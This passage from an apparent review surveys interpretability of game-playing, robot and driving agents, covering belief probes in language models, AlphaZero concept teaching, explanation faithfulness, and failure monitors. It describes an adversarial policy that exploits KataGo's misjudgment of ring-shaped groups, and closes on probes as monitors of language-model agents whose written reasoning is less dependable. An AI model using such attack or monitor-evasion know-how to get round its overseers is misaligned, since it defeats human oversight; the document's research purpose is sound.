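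Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 games, using the beliefs they had read from the activations. In about 95% of games, the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play. This figure makes the play look worse than it is, because it counts any gain, however small. Even a model that gives the best action 99% probability and the other 1% falls short of a perfect response. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random choice and perfect play, while acting on its internal belief would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

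It's less certain that the models fail to use a belief. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action should be better whatever the opponent does. In those games the models don't need a belief about their opponent, and poor play means they failed to compare the payoffs. The predictor fitted to the raw facts also did nearly as well as the probe at identifying the opponent's strategy, because counting past choices is enough. The results show that the models make poor use of information they have, but not that poor play always comes from failing to act on a belief.

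One cause, a preference for the label A, is easier to identify. The models often gave the best response more than 90% probability when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B, even if the internal belief clearly favoured B. When the researchers rearranged the labels, the preference followed the letter A. Probing for beliefs about the opponent would not reveal this preference, but knowing about it helps predict the models' moves.

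In the matrix game, adding a probe's direction moved the model's choices towards those expected under the new belief in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. These weak effects could mean that the models don't act on their beliefs, or that the probe's direction is only part of what they use. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' actions more, but the models didn't consistently earn more points.

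Models can choose better moves even when probes decode their beliefs less accurately. In the hardest version of the matrix game, the model had to work out from two payoff tables which type of opponent it faced. The probes were least accurate in this version, sometimes near chance, yet the larger models chose the best response more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past choices without working out its type. The prompts also contained different information, so the versions aren't fully comparable.

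In the matrix game, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Newer models may also do better. The gap between beliefs and actions largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but reappeared with three. Since outsiders can't read that model's activations, this result must be based on the beliefs it stated.

### What reinforcement learning changes

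Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied how a language model's representations change as it learns a game. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose moves in noughts and crosses, rewarding legal moves, best moves and the required format. The trained models found the best move in 27–76% of positions, compared with 0.4–8.0% for the original models when forced to use the same format.

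The improvement didn't carry over well between equivalent boards. If one board is a rotation or reflection of another, the correct moves correspond, but the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. Drawing the board with text characters instead of describing it in words reduced the best model's accuracy from 73% to 44%.

To see what had changed inside, Nagar and Tan processed the activations with sparse autoencoders trained on general text and reduced the results to a two-dimensional map. They then measured how well the map's main axis separated boards by various properties, using the F-statistic, which is larger when groups are further apart relative to the spread within them. For layer 12 of the best model:

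| Property of the board | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 |

Nagar and Tan conclude that training mainly made the model rely more on facts already visible in the prompt and did little for strategic concepts. The map supports only part of this, because it shows which properties account for the largest differences between activations, and a small difference can still decide a move. The figure for strategic situations also more than doubled. They themselves report that training changes which features dominate, without adding or removing information about the concepts.

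The models also chose moves on boards that can't occur in a real game, even though probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer. This is not very surprising, because nearly all impossible boards have too many noughts or crosses, which makes them easy to detect. Training also rewarded the models only for giving a move, so nothing in it taught them to flag impossible boards.

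### How far a represented answer predicts the move

In Leela's puzzle results, the correct move was the favourite at layer 13 in 76.7% of the solved puzzles and 43.7% of the forgotten ones, or about 18,100 and 3,800 puzzles. So when layer 13 favoured the correct move, the final policy chose it roughly 83% of the time. Layer 13's favourite is therefore a useful predictor of the final choice in these puzzles, but it's wrong in about one in six, and the errors are concentrated among sacrifices, where a mistake is serious.

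A represented answer is better evidence of what an agent could do with a small change than of what it will do. A little search recovers most of the solutions that Leela favours at an earlier layer but doesn't play, and so does steering. But in the general puzzles, Leela more often failed without favouring the solution at any layer. Conversely, language models in the hardest matrix game often chose well even when probes could barely decode the relevant belief. To predict a particular move, researchers need to trace the represented answer to the output and find out what else affects the choice on the way, such as a tendency to play safe or a preference for the letter A.

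## Turning the findings into an explanation people can use

The pathway that Lin and colleagues traced for the missed mate on h7 has 200 features, too many for anyone to follow. Which ones to include in an explanation depends on who is asking. A player who wonders how White can mate wants to know that a bishop protects the queen on h7 and a knight blocks Black's rook. The pawn on g2 would not come up in a chess lesson, but an auditor needs to hear about it to understand why the network preferred another move.

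### Why this move and not that one

The auditor is asking for a contrast between two moves. This makes it easier to select features, because softmax divides every move's term by the same sum, which drops out when we compare two probabilities:

ln(P(*a*) / P(*b*)) = score(*a*) − score(*b*)

A feature that raises the scores of both moves equally, perhaps because it marks the position as tactical, doesn't explain why the agent chose one over the other. In the h7 position, the mate had a probability of 28.8% and the pawn capture on g7 had 35.8%, so the difference in scores was ln(28.8 / 35.8) = −0.22. Removing the feature for the g2 pawn changed the probabilities to 90.6% and 1.2%, which made the difference ln(90.6 / 1.2) = 4.32. The feature is worth reporting because removing it shifted the difference by 4.54.

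The explanation should compare the agent's move with one the listener had in mind. Someone who wanted to castle learns little from a comparison with a queen move they never considered.

The listener also has to understand the names of the features. Go players have their own terms, and Tomlin and colleagues could predict many of them from a network's activations. But "force" and "up", which also have everyday meanings, scored only 0.56 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. An explanation in the players' language can be easy to read but vague about which internal pattern it describes. The players who rated Leela's features judged whether the marked squares looked consistent, so we can't know from their ratings whether the features would help anyone understand a move.

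### Looking for concepts that have no name

A strong agent's moves may depend partly on concepts that have no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts in AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters through examples.

They started with positions from AlphaZero's games against itself and kept those in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions should involve knowledge that the network acquired late in training. In each one, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected lines, which it visited less or valued clearly lower. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the activations that separates the two at every step *t*:

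*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Here *z*ₜ⁺ holds the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ holds those of a rejected line. Among the directions that meet these conditions, the researchers chose the one with the smallest Σ|*v*ᵢ|, which sets most of the weights to zero. A vector of zeros would meet the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it. If the plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

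In an invented example, the activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (1, 4) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) meets the conditions because 2 ≥ 1 and 3 ≥ 1, while (0, 1) fails at both steps. The first component is therefore a candidate for what the plan is about.

This method builds the contrast into the concept, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero chose the line because of the concept. Schut and colleagues tested whether concepts influence AlphaZero's choices by using strategic themes that people had already labelled. Adding a theme's direction to the activations helped AlphaZero's policy solve more puzzles on that theme, especially when the direction had done well on held-out positions. They report this test only for labelled themes, so there is weaker evidence that the new concepts influence AlphaZero's moves.

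### Is it teachable, and is it new?

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. For the first filter, they collected more positions that fit each concept. They then chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version's policy on some of the positions. If the concept is useful knowledge, the earlier version should then improve on the remaining positions.

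Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The comparison is important because a direction that only tracked how good a position is could also separate preferred lines from rejected ones. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the 2025 journal version of the study, reports that a student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

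The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857, although the raw inputs spanned almost the same number. For each concept, the researchers measured how well they could reconstruct *v* from *k* directions taken from each set:

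novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 initial candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A concept that passes both filters is expressed less well in human games than in AlphaZero's, but some people may still know it. The researchers accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, because any description in words will resemble ideas that people already have.

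### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the final stage were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

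| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and in one line this makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to two of four.

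Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32 given these counts. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less certain.

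Schut and colleagues compared each player's performance before and after studying AlphaZero's lines, but they describe no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. In the journal version, they also acknowledge that the first set may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they argue that grandmasters do this anyway. They could have used the same control they used for the student network, by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines for random positions. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

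Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forces the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that other moves carry no risk and give the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training did not favor such moves, because it learned to play against an equally strong opponent. A player could understand this, choose one of the other moves, and get no credit. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

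### From concepts to sentences

Puzzles may suit grandmasters, but most people would rather have a sentence. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used concepts from a Leela network to help GPT-4o, a language model, write chess commentary:

1. Score 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8's formulas, and for each concept keep the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest.
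2. Fit a linear probe for each concept to Leela's activations just before the policy and value outputs.
3. Run the probes on the positions before and after the move, and rank the concepts by how much their scores change.
4. Give GPT-4o the top concepts, the chess engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the board, and ask it for a comment.

In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. On its own, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that the move avoids exchanges. The probes picked out three concepts: pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. Given these concepts, GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the advance of Black's passed pawn on c3.

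Five players with an average online rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves, without being told to favour any one method. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 15.6 |
| Older commentary model | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 26.2 |
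| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 28.5 |

The older model was accurate partly because its comments contained so little information. Adding concepts made GPT-4o's comments about as accurate as the human ones, and more complete. The improvement was mainly in simple errors, with the rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces falling from 46% for GPT-4o alone to 28% with the engine and 20% with both the engine and concepts. Misjudgments of long-term advantages stayed at 26–28%.

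These results concern whether the comments are true of the position. To check the link to Leela, Kim and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy, which averaged 91%. That figure comes from positions with extreme scores, which are easier to classify than ordinary ones, and like any probe result, it does not show whether the network uses the concepts. The ranking measures what a move changes, and every move changes something, so the method can produce reasons even for a blunder that Leela would never play. The 50 moves also came from games between people, so the comments were not explaining decisions Leela had made.

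The concepts may have helped just by giving GPT-4o good hints. In another experiment, telling it that a position contained a mate in one raised its success at finding the mate from 56.4% to 73.6%. A true hint can lead a language model to a good reason for a move whether or not the chess network used that reason.

### An agent built to explain itself

Researchers can also design the agent so that its internal state is readable. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) does this for text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. The paper's agent, HEX-RL, stores facts such as "egg, in, nest" in a knowledge graph. A language model updates the graph by using the latest description to answer questions such as what the player is carrying.

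The facts fall into four groups: attributes of objects, the player's possessions, objects in the room, and other information such as locations. The network assigns attention weights to these facts when it chooses an action. To explain the action, the system selects the facts with the largest weights and inserts them into templates such as "I have *object*". This design reduced performance only slightly. Across nine games, the agent averaged 28.2% of the available points, compared with 30.8% for the best of four other agents.

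These explanations have a closer connection to the decision than Kim and colleagues' commentary, because the attention weights are part of the computation that chose the action. But they describe only part of it. The network combines two terms before choosing:

*v* = *q* + Σ *α*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

The second term contains the four groups of facts, *g*ᵢ, weighted by the attention *α*ᵢ that the explanation reports. The first term, *q*, carries the game's text and the full graph by a separate route, so the agent could choose an action because of something in *q* even though the explanation lists unrelated facts. The facts can also be true but unhelpful. When the agent takes a jewelled egg in the game *Zork*, the explanation is "egg is interactable".

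A second type of explanation covers a sequence of actions. The system searches hundreds of recorded games for steps that usually depend on one another, such as taking the egg before opening it. It then keeps the steps to which a language model trained on human games assigns a high probability, partly because this may make the explanation sound more natural. The result may describe the game's puzzles well, but this filter selects steps for how plausible they are as human play, not for whether they influenced the agent.

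Peng and colleagues asked forty participants, most of them unfamiliar with the games, to compare explanations based on the graph with ones that quoted the part of the game's text that received the most attention. The participants preferred the graph-based explanations for confidence in the agent's choice, human-likeness and understandability. Removing a reported fact from the agent's input and checking whether the action changes would test faithfulness more directly.

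### Can people predict the agent?

People who understand an agent should be able to predict what it will do in a new situation, so testing their predictions is better than asking whether they like an explanation. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) included such a test. Participants watched clips of an agent playing Pac-Man, and some of them also saw saliency maps that marked objects on the screen. They had to judge whether the maps belonged to the clip, explain the agent's movements and predict its next one. In one case, 60% of those who saw the maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the pellets.

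Participants could match maps to clips. The researchers also scored people's explanations by how well they agreed with the maps, which measures whether people can read a map but not whether their explanation is true of the agent. Greydanus and colleagues report that their maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about Atari agents. Chess players solved more puzzles with Puri and colleagues' maps, but they were looking for good moves, so their success doesn't show that they could predict the engine's mistakes.

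None of these studies compares explanations from internal representations with saliency maps. Peng and colleagues came closest by comparing facts with highlighted text, but they measured which explanation people preferred, not how well it helped them predict the agent's actions. A direct comparison would give each type of explanation to a different group, give a third group neither, and ask everyone to predict the agent's moves in new positions. Some of those moves should be errors, because a good chess player can predict many of a strong agent's good moves without knowing how it works.

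### Why a satisfying explanation can mislead

In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's comments were much more fluent than the forum users' comments (0.84 against 0.62) but much less accurate (0.36 against 0.62). A reader who can't check the chess and judges the comments by their fluency would trust GPT-4o's more.

An automatic judge had a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues built one from a GPT model with access to a chess engine's evaluation. It gave GPT-4o's comments 0.79 for relevance, while human judges gave them 0.49. For comments written by people, the two scores were almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues suggest training future commentary systems to score well with this judge. Since the judge doesn't measure correctness, this could make comments more persuasive without making them more accurate.

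The text-adventure study suggests that clear explanations also affect confidence in the agent. When Peng and colleagues asked participants to compare explanations, the one that made them more confident in the agent's choice tended to be the one they found easier to understand (correlation 0.70) and more human-like (0.67). Yet the agent averaged about 30 of 350 points on *Zork*, one of the study's three games. That score doesn't show which actions were mistakes, but participants who barely knew the game had little chance of spotting them.

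Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Atrey and colleagues found that the explanations researchers drew from saliency maps were often subjective and impossible to falsify. These studies don't measure misplaced trust directly. To do that, researchers would have to show people good and bad moves with equally convincing explanations and count how often the explanations lead them to accept the bad ones.

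An explanation can reduce the risk by giving the evidence for each claim and stating what is unknown. For the missed mate, it might read: "Without search, the network gave queen takes h7 a probability of 29%. Removing its feature for the pawn on g2 raised this to 91%. We don't know why the pawn has this effect." This is less satisfying than a story about a cautious player, but a reader can check every number in it.

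## Relying on internal explanations once the agent is deployed

The explanation of the missed mate covers one position, one version of the network, and play without search. People who deploy an agent also want to know whether it will fail in situations nobody has examined. This is hard to predict. Very strong Go programs had a systematic weakness for years, and researchers learned how serious it was by playing against the programs, not by examining their networks.

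### A blind spot in strong Go programs

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo can outplay any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but at that setting the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it, even though amateurs can beat the adversary.

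The adversary wins because KataGo misjudges certain large groups whose stones form a closed ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, but it often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The researchers examined KataGo's activations only after this. They compared positions containing a ring with nearly identical positions in which a small change had broken the ring. A few channels in layer 26 differed clearly, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. These differences suggest where the network goes wrong but not what it computes there. The researchers also knew which positions to compare because the adversary had already produced them.

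David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a mechanism for how its network could misjudge ring-shaped groups in the comments on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network was convolutional, so each layer could pass information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, it could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties along the way. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can return to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. A hypothetical ring with four liberties would seem to have eight after a second lap, so the network would rate it as much safer than it is.

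Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to correct the shortcut. He also found that the error consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea but noted that he had no explicit confirmation.

Part of Wu's explanation now looks weaker. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a Go program built on a transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. The program lost to the same kind of attack, although it had won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a convolutional network. The paper considers self-play the likely remaining cause, since an agent that plays only copies of itself may never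 have to learn the difficult cases. This fits Wu's point about rare positions. A transformer could also learn to count in a way that fails on rings, so double counting remains possible but unconfirmed.

Wu already knew of the problem. Writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he dated its discovery to around 2020 or 2021 and said that the other programs he tested shared it. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them. Someone can know that a program misjudges some odd positions without knowing that an opponent can force those positions in almost every game.

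### What changes outside the laboratory

The name given to a representation is harder to trust in unfamiliar situations. Suppose researchers had found a feature in KataGo that seemed to mean "this group is safe". It could have been right in almost every ordinary game and wrong about rings. Probes lost some accuracy even in Chess960, where researchers only shuffled the starting position. Researchers can test a name on situations built to separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it, and they can train an adversary to look for failures. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". An explanation checked only on ordinary games may also be reliable on average but fail in the worst cases.

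Without a list of correct moves, researchers can't easily choose test cases or tell which action was the mistake. The studies of Leela relied on puzzles with a known solution. *Analysing KataGo* (2025) can check whether the program finds exact solutions, but a robot can grasp a cup in many acceptable ways, and researchers usually learn only whether the whole attempt succeeded. They can still test a prediction about the agent, such as "the car will brake later if we remove this feature", without knowing when the car should brake.

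Retraining can make an explanation obsolete, since the explanation describes one set of parameters. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the dangerous rings. The original adversary's results declined until it won none of 50 games against one of the newer networks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though that network was using more search. The adversary used a slightly different form of the attack. Developers should repeat the probes and interventions on every new version. They also need new attacks, because a network can pass all the old tests and still have the underlying flaw.

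Software around the network can make the agent act differently from what the network's output alone would suggest. Search corrected most of Leela's errors on the lost chess puzzles, but it helped KataGo much less because the value estimates that guide the search were wrong too. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% at ten million, with 50 games played at each setting. Explaining a deployed agent's actions requires logs of the network's output, the search, and any rule that blocked or replaced an action.

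Limited time rules out most experiments while the agent is running. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Tracing a chess move feature by feature takes hundreds of extra runs of the network, while some robots choose an action 20 times a second. A monitor can still read features whose meaning researchers have already tested. The operator can also save the activations and inputs so that researchers can run interventions afterwards.

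Outsiders without access to the weights can't read or change activations. They can still test the agent's behaviour, and so can attackers. One of the paper's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. Keeping weights private therefore stops independent auditors from explaining a flaw but doesn't stop other people from exploiting it. A developer could give auditors supervised access, or run tests the auditors have written and publish all the results.

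### Warning that a robot will fail

Many of these problems arise at once in robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and output arm movements. Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on them to see whether internal features can be used to predict and explain failures.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested this with OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. They ran 500 simulated attempts at ten tasks, with a success rate of 51.6%, and kept 95 attempts for testing. At each step, a logistic model predicted failure from the average strength of each feature over the last 40 steps. They also restored saved states of the simulator and let the robot continue several times from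 each to estimate its chance of success. They defined the point of no return as the time after which this estimate never rises above 10%.

Before that point, the feature-based monitor distinguished later failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of monitor on the raw activations scored 0.65. The 95% intervals, 0.62–0.79 and 0.57–0.74, overlap a great deal, so the features may not be better. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduced false alarms but also lost many of the useful ones:

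| Alarm when predicted chance of failure reaches | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Nearly half of the attempts in this experiment failed. If a deployed robot failed only 5% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, 1,000 attempts at the strictest threshold would produce about 17 timely warnings for the 50 failures and 133 false alarms for the 950 successes. That is about eight false alarms for each timely warning.

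The monitor may also work partly by recognising which task the robot is doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so the task alone is a useful predictor of the outcome. The researchers' simplest baseline ignores the task and always predicts the more common outcome at that time step, so the monitor could beat it partly by recognising the task.

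To explain the failures, Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what happened when selected features became stronger. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed, and for one task the model described the arm moving towards a pot without holding it. Using the descriptions to identify matching clips gave an average AUROC of 0.76 across 12 pairs of features and tasks, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. But one description of a failure feature scored only 0.42. Because the descriptions are based on association, they may identify a symptom of the failure instead of its cause.

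### An alarm that comes with reasons

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule for naming features. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" and "the gripper will close next". They named a feature only if its precision was at least 90% and its recall at least 5%, and the name had to meet the same standard on new attempts.

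They also tested whether features for movements affect the arm. For 12 of 14 movements in OpenVLA, fixing one feature at a high value raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random changes of the same size did almost nothing. In another model, π0.5, strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction pushed the arm the opposite way, reducing the share of steps in the named direction from 36% to 6%. The name accurately predicted the movement, but an explanation that inferred the feature's effect from its name would have got the effect backwards.

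The monitor records which named features are active, how long they have been active, and how often they switch on and off. It combines these measurements *z*ⱼ in a weighted sum, so the difference between the current score *s* and the average for successful attempts *s̄* splits into separate contributions:

*s* − *s̄* = Σ *w*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ − *z̄*ⱼ)

In an invented example, the measurement for "the gripper will close next" has a weight of 2 and is 0.9 instead of its usual 0.4, so it adds 1.0 to the score. The measurement for "the bowl is in the gripper" has a weight of −1.5 and is 0 instead of its usual 0.6, so it adds 0.9. The monitor could then report that the robot decided to close its gripper but never represented having grasped the bowl. The score divides exactly into these contributions, but they explain why the alarm went off, and the policy may have failed for another reason. Some of the best-scoring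 monitors also include decision trees, whose scores don't divide this way.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a monitor to all the activations, without names. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor, with the share of successful attempts that triggered a false alarm in brackets:

| Model and tasks | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
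| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

Using named features therefore reduces accuracy only a little, if at all, but doesn't clearly improve it either. For π0.5 in simulation, the named features halved the false alarm rate, but that means about three false alarms instead of five in 88 successful attempts. The named features clearly beat a much simpler rule that raises an alarm when an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. That rule raised alarms 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features. Ahmed and colleagues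 measured these delays from the start of the failure, not from the point of no return, so some alarms may have come too late to help.

On the real robot, the results of both main monitors were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The best of several alternative monitors caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid and gave one false alarm in eight successful attempts. The researchers had specified the alternatives in advance but picked the best one by its results, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do on new attempts. The operator stopped failing attempts early, which left only about two seconds of failure to learn from.

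The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned each alarm into a short note, and 85–89% of its answers about the OpenVLA attempts matched the record of active features. But the notes named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, and a mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. On the real robot, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score. They often described a failure to place the lid when the robot had never grasped it, because features for holding the lid were briefly active. An engineer could therefore fix the wrong thing even when a note accurately reports the monitor's record.

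### Choosing features by what the robot does

A person who names a feature by watching videos may notice whatever fits the name. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead chose the key moments before looking at any feature. A program finds these moments from the path of the robot's gripper alone and groups similar ones, such as grasps or releases, across attempts. It then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at these moments. The researchers switched off the top features one at a time and let the robot try the task again.

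Switching off a top-ranked feature in OpenVLA's last layer reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off a feature chosen for high average activity reduced it only to about 64%, and switching off a randomly chosen one had no clear effect. Looking at events therefore helped to find features that affect the success rate.

The result didn't carry over to π0.5. In the part of the model that processes images and language, removing single features changed the success rate by less than three points. In the part that produces movements, removing a single top-ranked feature nearly always reduced success to almost zero, whichever ranking the researchers used. A feature whose removal stops the robot from doing anything useful explains very little about why the robot chose a particular movement.

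The study also shows why an autoencoder's reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the robot will still succeed when it uses the reconstruction. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations with the reconstruction, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 possible values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and such errors build up over an attempt. Monitors that only read features don't disturb the robot, but they can't detect anything the autoencoder leaves out.

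Success rates can hide smaller effects. Strengthening one feature in π0.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average without failing the task, and strengthening another added 7.2 cm on a different task. The ranking had picked only the second feature; the first came from the random control group. In a small trial on a real robot, weakening selected features left the gripper farther from the coloured chips it was supposed to approach. Jin and colleagues limited the strength of these changes because larger ones could cause violent movements. The experiments that would give the best evidence about a physical agent can therefore be unsafe to run.

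### What driving models notice too late

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied models that drive in a simulator. One learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by reinforcement learning, and some tests included a third that predicts the paths of several vehicles. Linear probes predicted which of 64 grid cells another vehicle would occupy in one to four seconds, and did better with the models' activations than with the raw input. With more training data, the models represented nearby vehicles better relative to distant ones, but still didn't single out those on a dangerous course.

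The researchers then looked at simulated collisions. If a model predicts a crash, the probe's signal should grow around the other vehicle several seconds before impact. In the imitating model, the signal became clearly concentrated near that vehicle only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, although it crashed much less often, so there were fewer cases. Late prediction seems a plausible explanation of the crashes, but the probe may work less well in rare situations. The analysis also covers only collisions, so it doesn't show whether the signal appears earlier when the car avoids a crash, or how often it appears when there is no danger. Researchers would need to know both to use the signal as a warning.

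A simpler experiment, which needed no probe, revealed another problem. When the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, the cars left the road more often and made less progress. The models had apparently come to depend on the presence of traffic.

Jeon and colleagues also changed each model's representation of another vehicle's future position, then used a second probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for the third. Where they had replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, the plan often became safer. But a plan read from activations is not the path the car drove, and in the Sokoban experiments, changing the agent's own planned direction often failed to change its next step. The driving results show that one representation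 influences another, but not that correcting the prediction would prevent a crash.

### Monitoring language-model agents

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring its models. Reading activations could help because it doesn't require the model to write down what it represents. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, probes were usually more accurate than the models' own statements, so a monitor could use a probe to flag an action that conflicts with what the model appears to represent.

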